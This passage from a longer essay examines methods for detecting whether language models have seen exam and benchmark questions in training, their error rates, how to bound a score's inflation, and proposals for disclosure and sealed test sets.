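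Some judges may also have replied to the text instead of continuing it. When Lau and colleagues ran their own probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both of which were among Sunkavalli's judges, 93% of the replies without added context were in the voice of an assistant talking to a user. The set-ups differed, so the same thing may not have happened in the essay audit. But comparing real essays with synthetic ones can't reveal this problem, because a model that doesn't continue any text has low overlap with both. Testing each judge on a passage that every model has memorized, such as a famous speech, would have shown whether the probe could work on that judge.

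The judges' marks on the Brazilian essays provide some reassurance about contamination. Their correlations with the human marks were only 0.47 to 0.56, and would have been much higher if the judges had memorized the human marks for most of the essays and used them.

### Guessing a masked option

For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can hide one of the wrong options, show the model everything else, and ask for the exact wording of the hidden option. Someone who knows biology can tell that plants give off oxygen, but not that the third wrong option was "argon". Chunyuan Deng and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known result, in which OpenAI models guessed 52% and 57% of the hidden MMLU options exactly.

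Those rates don't prove exposure, because many wrong options are easy to guess. If the visible options are 2, 4 and 8, the hidden one may well be 16. A high rate is good evidence of exposure only if the same model does much worse on new questions of the same kind. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three models guessed far fewer options on newly generated questions than on three published benchmarks. This supports the method, although the new questions may also have had less predictable options.

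A low rate doesn't rule out exposure to the answer, because a tutoring site's worked solution often leaves out the wrong options.

Janicki and colleagues tested a similar probe that hides a name in a passage. GPT-4o correctly guessed 61% of the names in research papers from 2020, but also 50% of those in papers published after its training cutoff. Treating a correct guess as proof of exposure would have produced a false alarm rate of 50%.

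### Removing, reordering or rewording the question

Another test shows the model only the options, without the question. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, shuffled each question's options four times, asked the model to pick the "correct" one each time, and flagged the question if the model picked the official answer often enough. To measure the error rates, they trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 questions from one benchmark and mixed these with 5,000 from another. They also tested an earlier method that checks whether a model prefers the options in their published order. The false alarm rates here are calculated from the recall and precision they report.

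| Rule for flagging a question | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer at least 2 times out of 4 | 85% | 26% |
| Official answer at least 3 times out of 4 | 77% | 16% |
| Official answer all 4 times | 58% | 5% |
| Earlier method, best setting | 60% | 55% |

The earlier method did barely better than chance. The options-only probe did well, but under favourable conditions. The model had just trained on each contaminated question three times, and the clean questions came from a different benchmark, whose options may simply be harder to guess from.

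A model can also pick the right option without seeing the question by inferring it from the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that models could answer 83% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark from the options alone. After cases where the models had correctly inferred the question were excluded, only 6% remained. Success without the question can therefore reflect reasoning as well as memory.

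If a model has learned the answer to a question's exact wording, its score should fall when the question is reworded to require the same knowledge. The score can also fall because the new wording is harder or ambiguous. To separate these explanations, researchers need to reword some questions that the model can't have seen and check whether the score on those falls less. A stable score shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact wording, but a model trained on several paraphrases would also have a stable score.

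Song and colleagues tried a more elaborate version with 12 models and 100 questions. Several copies of a model each deleted part of a question, reworded it and added noise, and another copy answered using only their combined output. Ten of the 12 models did better with eight copies rewriting the question than with a single copy passing it on as fully as possible. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments triggered recall of the benchmark. But every rewriting copy received the whole question and could have included hints about the answer, and having eight versions also makes a single bad rewrite less harmful.

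### Testing for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a test with a known false alarm rate. The test uses the order in which a benchmark file lists its questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not assign it a higher probability than any other order.

The researcher calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions many times and repeats the calculation. The p-value is

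p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the model gives the file's published order a higher probability than each of 999 random shuffles, p is 1/1000, meaning that this would happen only once in a thousand tests if the model had not seen the file. A positive result is strong evidence that the model has seen the file itself, not just similar questions. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to open models with about 7 billion parameters, using a threshold of 0.001, and flagged all but one of them for at least one dataset.

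A null result doesn't rule out exposure to individual questions on scattered web pages, or to the same questions in another order. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't supply.

Official papers often violate the test's main assumption. Examiners commonly put easier questions first and group questions by topic, so a model that has never seen a paper might still prefer its published order. Vietnam's exam has the opposite problem. Candidates receive different variants of the paper, so a model that saw the same questions in several orders might not prefer any of them.

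### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means using a model's behaviour to decide whether a particular text was in its training data. The classic methods use the probability that the model assigns to each word, on the principle that familiar text is less surprising. A standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the words)

Perplexity is 2 if every word has a probability of 0.5, and 1.25 if every word has a probability of 0.8. Simple or formulaic text has low perplexity even if the model hasn't seen it.

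Min-K%, which *LNE-Blocking* (2025) defines alongside perplexity, averages the negative log probabilities of only the least probable words in a text. Suppose a ten-word sentence has two surprising words, and the method uses the bottom 20%. If a model gives those two words probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the average is 3.9. If it gives them 0.20 and 0.30, the average is 1.4, which suggests that the sentence was in the model's training data.

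Newer methods test how added context changes a model's predictions. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduced CoDeC, which places other passages from the same dataset before the text being tested. These passages help a model predict an unfamiliar text but tend to disturb its recall of a memorised one. Lau and colleagues adapted the method to need only the model's predicted next word, not its probabilities. They check predictions at 16 positions in each document, with and without three related extracts, and compare how often the extracts correct a prediction with how often they spoil one.

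These are the detection rates for whole datasets on the 11 open models, with each method set to give 5% false alarms:

| Method | Needs probabilities | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprise over all words | Yes | 12.0% |
| Min-K% | Yes | 13.4% |
| CoDeC | Yes | 69.8% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | No | 89.3% |

CoDeC's developers reported an AUC of 99.9%, and Lau and colleagues measured 96.1%. But at a low false alarm rate, CoDeC missed almost a third of the datasets that were in the training data, so even with a high AUC, a null result can be weak evidence that a dataset wasn't used in training.

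The figure of 89.3% comes from fairly small, older models. When Lau and colleagues tried their probe on five commercial models, it didn't work for the two Claude models, which kept replying as assistants. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, it didn't clearly separate well-known texts from texts written in 2026. All five models scored no higher on MMLU than on the new texts. MMLU has been public since 2020 and many of its questions are on study websites, so it is much more likely that the probe failed than that none of the models had seen MMLU. Lau and colleagues suggest that when a model already predicts nearly every word correctly, there are too few changes for the probe to count.

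Later training can also hide signs of contamination. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), most detection methods do little better than chance on reasoning models after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. In *DVD* (2026), established methods also performed poorly on models trained on reworded test questions, with AUCs near or below 0.5, the score expected from chance.

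### Checking whether questions appear online

Researchers can also search the web for the exam questions. Balepur and colleagues entered each multiple-choice question and its answer into a search service, then had a language model decide whether any result contained the same question. They compared the model's decisions with those of a person who had searched for 229 questions in four search engines.

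The best combination, Google with GPT-5, was right in 86% of the cases where it reported a match. It found about 56% of the questions the person found and had a false alarm rate of about 11%, based on the other published figures. Its kappa with the person was 0.44, while kappa with another search service, Tavily, was only 0.20.

Finding a benchmark question online shows only that a developer could have collected it. A search may also miss a question that a developer did collect, because the search service doesn't index the page or the page has since disappeared. Exam questions are especially likely to be online because students share them on flashcard and tutoring sites. Balepur and colleagues found online 45% of the questions in MMLU, 39% of a set of school science questions and 24% of a set from the American SAT, but at most 6% of the questions in most benchmarks written by crowdworkers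 or models.

On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on the questions found online and 75% on the others. Contamination could explain the gap, but common textbook questions may be both easier and more widely copied. The models did slightly worse on the SAT questions found online than on the other SAT questions. Removing the online questions from all 12 benchmarks didn't change the models' ranking.

### Three experiments on MMLU

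*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) combined three of these methods to compare contamination across subjects. It ran a web search and a masking probe on nine MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects, and a rewording test on another 100 questions from six subjects. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B.

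| Subject group | Questions | Found by web search | Masked option largely reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 171 | 18.1% | 55.9% |
| Professional subjects | 126 | 12.7% | 44.8% |
| Social sciences | 99 | 12.1% | 39.1% |
| Humanities | 117 | 10.3% | 38.0% |

The web search counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. It flagged 13.8% of the questions. It used Tavily, which did poorly in Balepur and colleagues' comparison, and their own search found more than three times as large a share of MMLU. The two searches also used different criteria, but a rate that varies this much with the method is a poor estimate of exposure.

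The samples are too small to rank subjects. Philosophy had the highest rate, at 66.7% (six questions out of nine), with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 93%. Even the 7.8-point difference between science and the humanities has an interval of roughly ±8 points.

Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination adds 5.4 points to accuracy in science. They calculated this by multiplying accuracy (0.74), the contamination rate (0.181) and a fixed factor of 0.4, not by comparing scores.

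For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and a version that described key names and terms indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with the paraphrases and to 54.5% with the indirect versions, which is a drop of 7.0 points for the latter. But the paper's breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points for the same test. Differences in subject size can't explain the gap, because each subject has roughly the same number of questions.

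The indirect versions also require an extra step of reasoning, since the model has to work out what the description refers to. There were no unseen questions for comparison, so we can't tell how much accuracy would have fallen without any contamination. GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on its own paraphrases than on the originals, which we wouldn't expect if it had memorised the originals.

Law and ethics had the largest drops, 19.8 points each. The researchers say this matches the high contamination that the web search found in those areas. But the two subjects they tested, Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, are not among the 15 most contaminated subjects they list, and the humanities, which include ethics, had the lowest contamination rate of any group.

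The masking probe produced the most striking figure, flagging 72.5% of questions on average. It flagged a question if the model reconstructed at least half of a hidden wrong option or filled in a missing word from the question. But anyone who knows the subject can fill in many such words. Most biology students, for example, would complete "Plants give off oxygen during ____" with "photosynthesis". The researchers compared the results with random guessing rather than with results on new questions of the same kind, so the 72.5% can't be interpreted as a contamination rate.

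The results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest a technical fault. The model answered only 29.2% of the original questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It reconstructed no hidden option or word exactly, but partly reconstructed 76.6% of the options. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as a sign of a different kind of memory. A simpler explanation is that their program scored the model's long reasoning instead of its final answer, since a long text can easily contain half the words of a short option.

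The paper's best evidence is that the web search and the masking probe rank the four subject groups in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would match only one time in 24. But science questions often have standard terms and numbers as options, which may make them easier both to guess and to find online.

### What a null result is worth

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has seen an exam. We run a probe with a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and it finds nothing. Of 200 similar cases, the model has seen the exam in 100 and hasn't in the other 100. The probe misses 70 of the first group and correctly passes 95 of the second. The probability of contamination after a null result is therefore

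70 / (70 + 95) = 42%

The probe's result has barely changed our estimate of the probability of contamination. If the probe had a detection rate of 90%, it would miss only ten of the 100 contaminated cases, and the probability would fall to 10 / (10 + 95) = 9.5%.

A positive result tells us more. With the weaker probe it raises the probability to 30 / (30 + 5) = 86%. The same calculation for some of the probes above, starting from 50%, gives:

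| Probe | Detection rate | False alarm rate | After a null result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, Llama 3.1 70B on Wikipedia | 6.1% | 2.8% | 49% | 69% |
| Min-K% | 13.4% | 5% | 48% | 73% |
| Options only, right all 4 times | 58.3% | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| CoDeC | 69.8% | 5% | 24% | 93% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 89.3% | 5% | 10% | 95% |

These figures assume that the probe works as well on the exam as it did in the experiment. On a commercial model that replies as an assistant, the probe's detection rate may be close to its false alarm rate, in which case a null result leaves the probability near 50%.

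The final probability also depends on the starting one. For an exam paper that has been on revision websites for five years, a starting probability of 90% may be more reasonable. A null result from the probe that detects 30% would then lower it only to 87%, and one from the probe that detects 90% would lower it to 49%.

Running several weak probes helps less than it seems to, because probes often fail for the same reason. Three null results from independent probes that each detect 30% of contamination would lower the probability of contamination from 50% to about 29%. But if the training data contained only a paraphrase of the exam, a continuation probe, an order test and Min-K% may all miss it, and the second and third null results add almost no evidence.

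Paraphrases also weaken a good probe. Suppose half of all contamination comes from exact copies, which a probe detects 90% of the time, and half from paraphrases, which it flags 5% of the time, no more often than unseen text. Its overall detection rate is then 47.5%, and a null result lowers the probability of contamination from 50% to 36%. If all contamination came from exact copies, the same result would lower it to 9.5%.

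### Why exams are hard to probe

Exam papers contain a lot of formulaic wording. A model trained on ten years of chemistry papers can continue "Answer all questions. Show your" on a paper that was not in its training data. Synthetic essays and news articles are poor controls because they don't share this wording. A better control is a paper from the same board that candidates sat after the model's training ended.

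Short answers give contamination tests little text to work with. The essays in Sunkavalli's audit had at least 70 words after the opening, but a one-word answer such as "oxygen" leaves a model nothing to continue, and a correct guess shows only that the model knows some biology. Tests that hide a wrong option don't work on Vietnamese true/false questions, which have no wrong options to hide.

A single exam paper also has few questions. Suppose a model correctly guesses 15% of masked options on unseen papers and 30% on papers it has seen. If we flagged the model for guessing at least eight correctly on a 25-question paper, the false alarm rate would be about 2.5%, but we would detect a seen paper only 49% of the time. Pooling ten such papers would make detection almost certain if the model had seen them all, but if it had seen only some, the result wouldn't show which. The order test can't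 give strong evidence from the four true/false questions on a Vietnamese paper, because they have only 24 possible orders and p can't fall below about 0.04.

Famous source texts can cause false alarms. A literature exam may include a well-known poem, a history exam part of a constitution, and a law exam a section of a statute. A model that continues the poem word for word has probably seen the poem, but it may not have seen the exam.

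Researchers can test for contamination by probing only what the examiner wrote, especially arbitrary details. In the Thai bar question about the two former directors, the directors bought 20 refrigerators, a detail the law does not determine. A model that supplied this detail after reading only the opening would very probably have seen the question. If it suggested a different purchase, it might still have read the official answer.

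## What a score supports when exposure is unknown

Suppose a model scores 93% on a published exam with a pass mark of 75%. The developer keeps the training data secret, the exam was published before the training cutoff, and probes have found no sign that the model saw it. Researchers could discard the score, accept it with a caveat, or estimate how far exposure to the exam could have changed it.

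### Discarding the score

The best argument for discarding the score is that exposure is common and developers' filters miss most of it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's published training data for duplicates of benchmark questions, including passages that pose the same problem in different words. They covered all the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the rest. They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. One fine-tuning dataset contained at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle benchmark word for word. The best standard filter they tried removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates.

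New exams are also easy to get. If the exam board will release another paper in June and the decision can wait until then, there is little reason to rely on last year's paper.

Discarding every score for which exposure is unknown would throw out nearly every closed model's score on a published exam, including the informative ones. A low score is still evidence of weak ability, because exposure mostly raises scores. If the models that did badly on the Japanese bar exam had already seen the questions, their results would be even stronger evidence of weak ability.

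### Accepting the score with a caveat

The case for accepting the score is that it may barely change if the model saw the exam only a few times in training. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to ten copies did about as well as those trained on none, while models trained on about 100 copies scored close to the maximum.

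Later training on other text can reduce or erase the advantage a model gains from seeing test questions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that models trained on five times the standard amount of text for their size could forget even examples repeated 144 times. *Train Once, Answer All* also found that the advantage faded, but at the end of training, accuracy was still measurably higher on questions that had been repeated 144 times.

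Long answers are harder to reproduce from memory. Schaeffer and colleagues made the output more random in the largest model they had trained on 316 copies. Its accuracy fell by about 45% on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens (word fragments) and by almost 100% at 400 tokens, which is shorter than many exam essays.

These results offer only weak reassurance about leading models. The largest model in the MATH experiment had 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. A model trained on an exam during fine-tuning also has less training left in which to forget it. And a model could earn marks on an essay by remembering the points in the mark scheme, without reproducing an essay word for word.

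In *What a difference two years make*, Kortemeyer (2026) used AI to mark 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich and compared the marks with those of teaching assistants. A straight-line fit to the human totals explained 94% of the variation in GPT-6 Astra's totals, compared with 46% for the system used in the 2024 study. Kortemeyer cautions that Astra could have trained on the questions and worked solutions, because students sat the exam in January 2024, more than two years before the model's stated training cutoff.

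Kortemeyer writes that exposure "cannot be established from the available records". Knowing the problem would not have told the model what a particular student wrote, Kortemeyer explains, but familiarity might still have helped, and the study can't isolate its effect. Kortemeyer recommends testing on new exams.

The caveat is probably enough here. The model received the worked solutions and the rubric with every student's exam, so remembering them would have added little. If the model had been taking the exam itself, remembering them could have affected its score much more, and readers would need some idea of how much.

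### Bounding the effect

Let S be the model's score, c the share of questions it has seen, and A its accuracy on the rest. If it answered every seen question correctly, then S = c + (1 − c) × A, which gives

A = (S − c) / (1 − c)

For a score of 0.93:

| Share of questions seen | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |

On a 100-question exam, for example, a model that had seen 50 questions would have got 43 of the other 50 right. Its accuracy on the rest falls to the pass mark P when

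c = (S − P) / (1 − P) = (0.93 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.72

The model would have to have seen 72 of the 100 questions for its accuracy on the other 28 to be no better than a bare pass. If it had scored 0.80, having seen 20 would have been enough.

Where questions carry different marks, as in the Vietnamese exam, c should be the share of marks.

The most important assumption is that seen and unseen questions are equally hard. The formula gives the model's accuracy on the unseen questions, but we want its clean score, which is what it would have scored on the whole paper without exposure. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. If exam questions follow the same pattern, the unseen ones are harder than average and the formula underestimates the clean score. If half the questions were seen and that half is easier by 10 percentage points,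 the clean score would be 0.91 instead of 0.86.

The seen questions may instead be harder, since students may ask for help online mainly with hard questions. If the seen half were 10 points harder, the clean score would be 0.81. In the extreme case, the model would have got every seen question wrong without exposure, and its clean score would be S − c. That score is only 0.43 if the model has seen half the questions, and it falls to the pass mark at c = 0.18. The formula is therefore not a true lower bound without the assumption of equal difficulty.

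A second assumption is that seeing some questions doesn't help with the others. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It didn't rise on a related benchmark, though Olmo 3 had started close to chance on that one. The formula leaves such gains in the clean score. Whether they belong there depends on what the score is supposed to show, as with gains from practice on past papers.

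### How much does exposure add?

Assuming that a model answers every seen question correctly is often much too pessimistic. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 four-option programming tasks that nobody could answer from the question alone. Singh then trained two copies of each model on the answers to opposite halves of the tasks, repeating each answer many times. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from about 25% to at most 36%, so the models still got most of the seen questions wrong.

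If exposure raises accuracy on the seen questions by g, then

clean score = S − c × g

This version doesn't require the seen and unseen questions to be equally difficult. If half the questions were seen and exposure raised the score on those by 10 points, a score of 0.93 becomes 0.88, close to the 0.86 from the first formula. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.55, whereas the first formula gives 0.20, so the first formula is most useful for high scores.

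The second formula also suits official exams better. A board usually publishes a paper as a single file, so a model may well have seen all of it or none of it. If it has seen the whole paper, the first formula fails because no unseen questions remain. The second gives S − g, so the model in our example would still pass unless exposure had added more than 18 points.

Having seen the exam questions could have raised a model's score substantially. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four models on 100 benchmark questions, and accuracy on those questions rose by an average of 25 points relative to questions left out of the training.

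They also propose a way to estimate a particular model's advantage. They rewrite each published question twice, keeping its facts and answer, and compare the model's accuracy on the original and rewritten versions. To control for changes in difficulty, they do the same with private questions that no model can have seen. They then add an allowance for differences between the private questions and the benchmark, and show how the result changes as the allowance grows from 0 to 10 points.

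Suppose the advantage on published wording is between −2 and 5 points, the gap on the private questions is between −3 and 4, and the allowance is 2. The part due to exposure is then between −2 − 4 − 2 = −8 and 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points. This range is wide, but it is more informative than a verdict. When Opoku and Banahene tested their rule for declaring an advantage, it detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5 to 11% of audits.

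They audited five open models on two benchmarks and found no clear advantage on the published wording over reworded questions. In four of the ten model-benchmark combinations, the advantage was at most about five points. But this comparison misses any gain that survives rewording. In the four deliberately trained models, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on rewritten questions the models had never seen, so the audit would have detected only about 6 points of the gain. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a measured advantage of five points could mean a total gain of about 21. The ratio is very uncertain, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' much smaller models, rewording removed the whole gain.

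### Rankings can reverse with much less exposure

To compare two models, we can put the rival's score in place of the pass mark in the first formula. If only the leader has seen any questions, its accuracy on the rest falls to the rival's level at these points:

| Leader's score | Rival's score | Share seen by the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.91 | 22% |
| 0.93 | 0.92 | 12.5% |
| 0.62 | 0.60 | 5% |

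If both models have seen the same share of the questions, their order doesn't change. But if the rival in the first row has seen half the questions, the lead disappears when the leader has seen only 11 percentage points more.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that contamination rarely changed how models ranked. They compared the rankings of 47 public models on four benchmarks with their rankings on reworded versions of the questions. The correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an advantage specific to that model under two separate checks. The method could detect large effects, since a model deliberately trained on one benchmark's test questions fell 17 places.

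This is good evidence that contamination doesn't greatly change the order of a long leaderboard, but much weaker evidence about the order of models with similar scores. The 47 models differ widely in ability, which keeps the correlation high even if some models move three places, and a move that size matters a lot among the top four. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and rewording the questions can fail to reveal most of the gain from exposure. Xiao and Cheng's second check, which used newly written questions, gave a correlation of 0.972 overall but only 0.862 on one benchmark.

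If all the models have seen the exam paper, their ranking may still be correct, but their scores will all be too high for a fair comparison with the human candidates, who hadn't seen it before the exam.

How to treat a score therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support. We can usually report a fail with a caveat, and a comfortable pass with a bound on how much prior exposure could have raised the score. If one model leads another by two points on a published exam paper, I would discard the comparison and wait for a new exam.

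### What developers and benchmark authors could disclose

Developers could replace much of this guesswork without publishing their training data. For each version of a model, they could state when training ended, including fine-tuning. They could also search the data for an exam and report how many questions they found, in how many copies, and whether they looked for reworded versions. If the data is open, outsiders can run this search themselves. After Spiesberger and colleagues found the logic puzzles in Olmo 3's data, its developers fixed the error.

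For those who publish scores, Angulo and colleagues propose a short form with four fields:

- scores for subgroups of questions
- how the testers ran the model, including the number of attempts
- what they did about each of the five types of contamination
- whether anyone can generate fresh questions of the same kind

"Unknown" is a valid entry for contamination, but it should come with a reason: nobody outside the developer could find out, nobody checked, or somebody knows and won't say. A closed model's direct exposure to last year's biology exam paper would usually be unknown because outsiders couldn't find out. Whether the model had searched the web would also be unknown if the testers didn't check, but they could have avoided that.

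The form can't stop anybody from making a false statement, but it does make omissions easier to notice. To see how much people already disclose, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents, looking at the first capability score in each. These are the shares of the 38 eligible documents that fully reported five of the eight items:

| Item | Developers' system cards (12) | Benchmark papers (19) | Third-party reports (7) |
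|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for subgroups | 0% | 63% | 43% |
| How testers ran the model | 0% | 21% | 14% |
| Direct exposure to the questions | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Exposure to similar questions | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Whether fresh questions can be generated | 0% | 21% | 0% |

No document covered all five types of contamination. None of the system cards, in which developers describe new models, fully reported any of the eight items. But a system card covers dozens of tests, and the audit did not count precautions that applied only to other tests in the same document.

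The exact percentages are uncertain because the coders often disagreed. On the 29 documents used to measure agreement, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder recoded five of their own documents, kappa between the old and new codes was 0.84. Some of the low values understate agreement. For two items, the coders gave the same code 79% of the time, but kappa was zero because nearly every code was "absent".

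In other cases the coders really did disagree, about what counted as full reporting of subgroups and about when a model could have obtained answers during a test at all. One author settled these disputes. Different decisions could have put the overall share of documents with full subgroup scores anywhere from 14% to 51%, instead of the reported 39%. The audit supports the broad conclusion that disclosure is poor, but not fine comparisons between organisations.

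### Private test sets

Benchmark builders can avoid some of this uncertainty by keeping their questions secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. They base this on the SAT, an American university admission test. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

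Secrecy is harder to maintain when an AI model takes the exam. A student remembers a few questions, but a company that runs a closed model receives the full text of every question and could store it. A contract can reduce this risk, as with the service Kortemeyer used, which excludes customers' data from future training. The evaluator could also run the model itself, as the US standards institute NIST does with the face recognition software that companies submit. AI developers would then have to hand over their models or allow testing in a sealed environment. Even then, secrecy prevents only direct exposure, one of the five types.

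Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that private tests create new problems. Scale AI runs private leaderboards that rank OpenAI's models, and it also sells training data to customers including OpenAI. Such an evaluator has a financial reason to write tests that suit its clients. Bansal and Maini say they see no such bias in Scale AI's current rankings, but they propose that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties.

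Having the same experts write a model's training examples and later judge its answers could distort results even if everyone acts in good faith, because the experts may favour answers that resemble their own. Bansal and Maini simulated this by using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two companies' experts. They fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude compare the two copies on about 800 requests. Claude chose the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 49.3% of the time.

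The experiment shows that the choice of judge matters, but not which judge was biased. If the Claude-trained copy really was better, GPT-4o may have been the biased one. The experts were also language models, so the size of the effect may differ with human experts.

I worry more about losing outside inspection. Nguyen and colleagues could find the imbalance in the Vietnamese answer keys only because the ministry had published them. If the keys had been secret, a model could have gained marks from the imbalance without any outsider knowing why.

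### A public rubric with sealed questions

Parts of an official rubric can stay public because they don't reveal any particular question. Examples are the Thai Bar Council's tiers, the Vietnamese scale for true/false questions and the International Baccalaureate's level descriptions. But a mark scheme for a single question contains the answer, so it has to stay private until the test is over.

Truong and colleagues would keep more of the benchmark secret, including the rules for matching answers to the key and combining marks, because developers can train models to exploit a known rule. The InfiMed-ORBIT experiment with rubric-based training showed that public rubrics carry this risk. But candidates in official exams usually know how the board will mark them, and hiding the rule would prevent outsiders from noticing the preferences built into it. I would publish the general rule and keep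 only the questions and their mark schemes private.

Many exam boards already keep a new paper secret until candidates sit it and publish it afterwards. A benchmark builder could follow a similar timetable:

1. Publish the general rubric and the exact versions of the models to be tested.
2. Publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed questions and mark schemes, so that outsiders can later check that nobody changed them.
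3. Run every model once, without web access.
4. Release the questions, mark schemes, answers and marks.

The last step lets outsiders inspect the exam paper again, but it also means the paper can provide clean scores only once. The builder then needs a new paper for each round and a frozen older model as a control. Writing a paper is expensive for a small team, but a builder who works with an exam board gets a full one every year.
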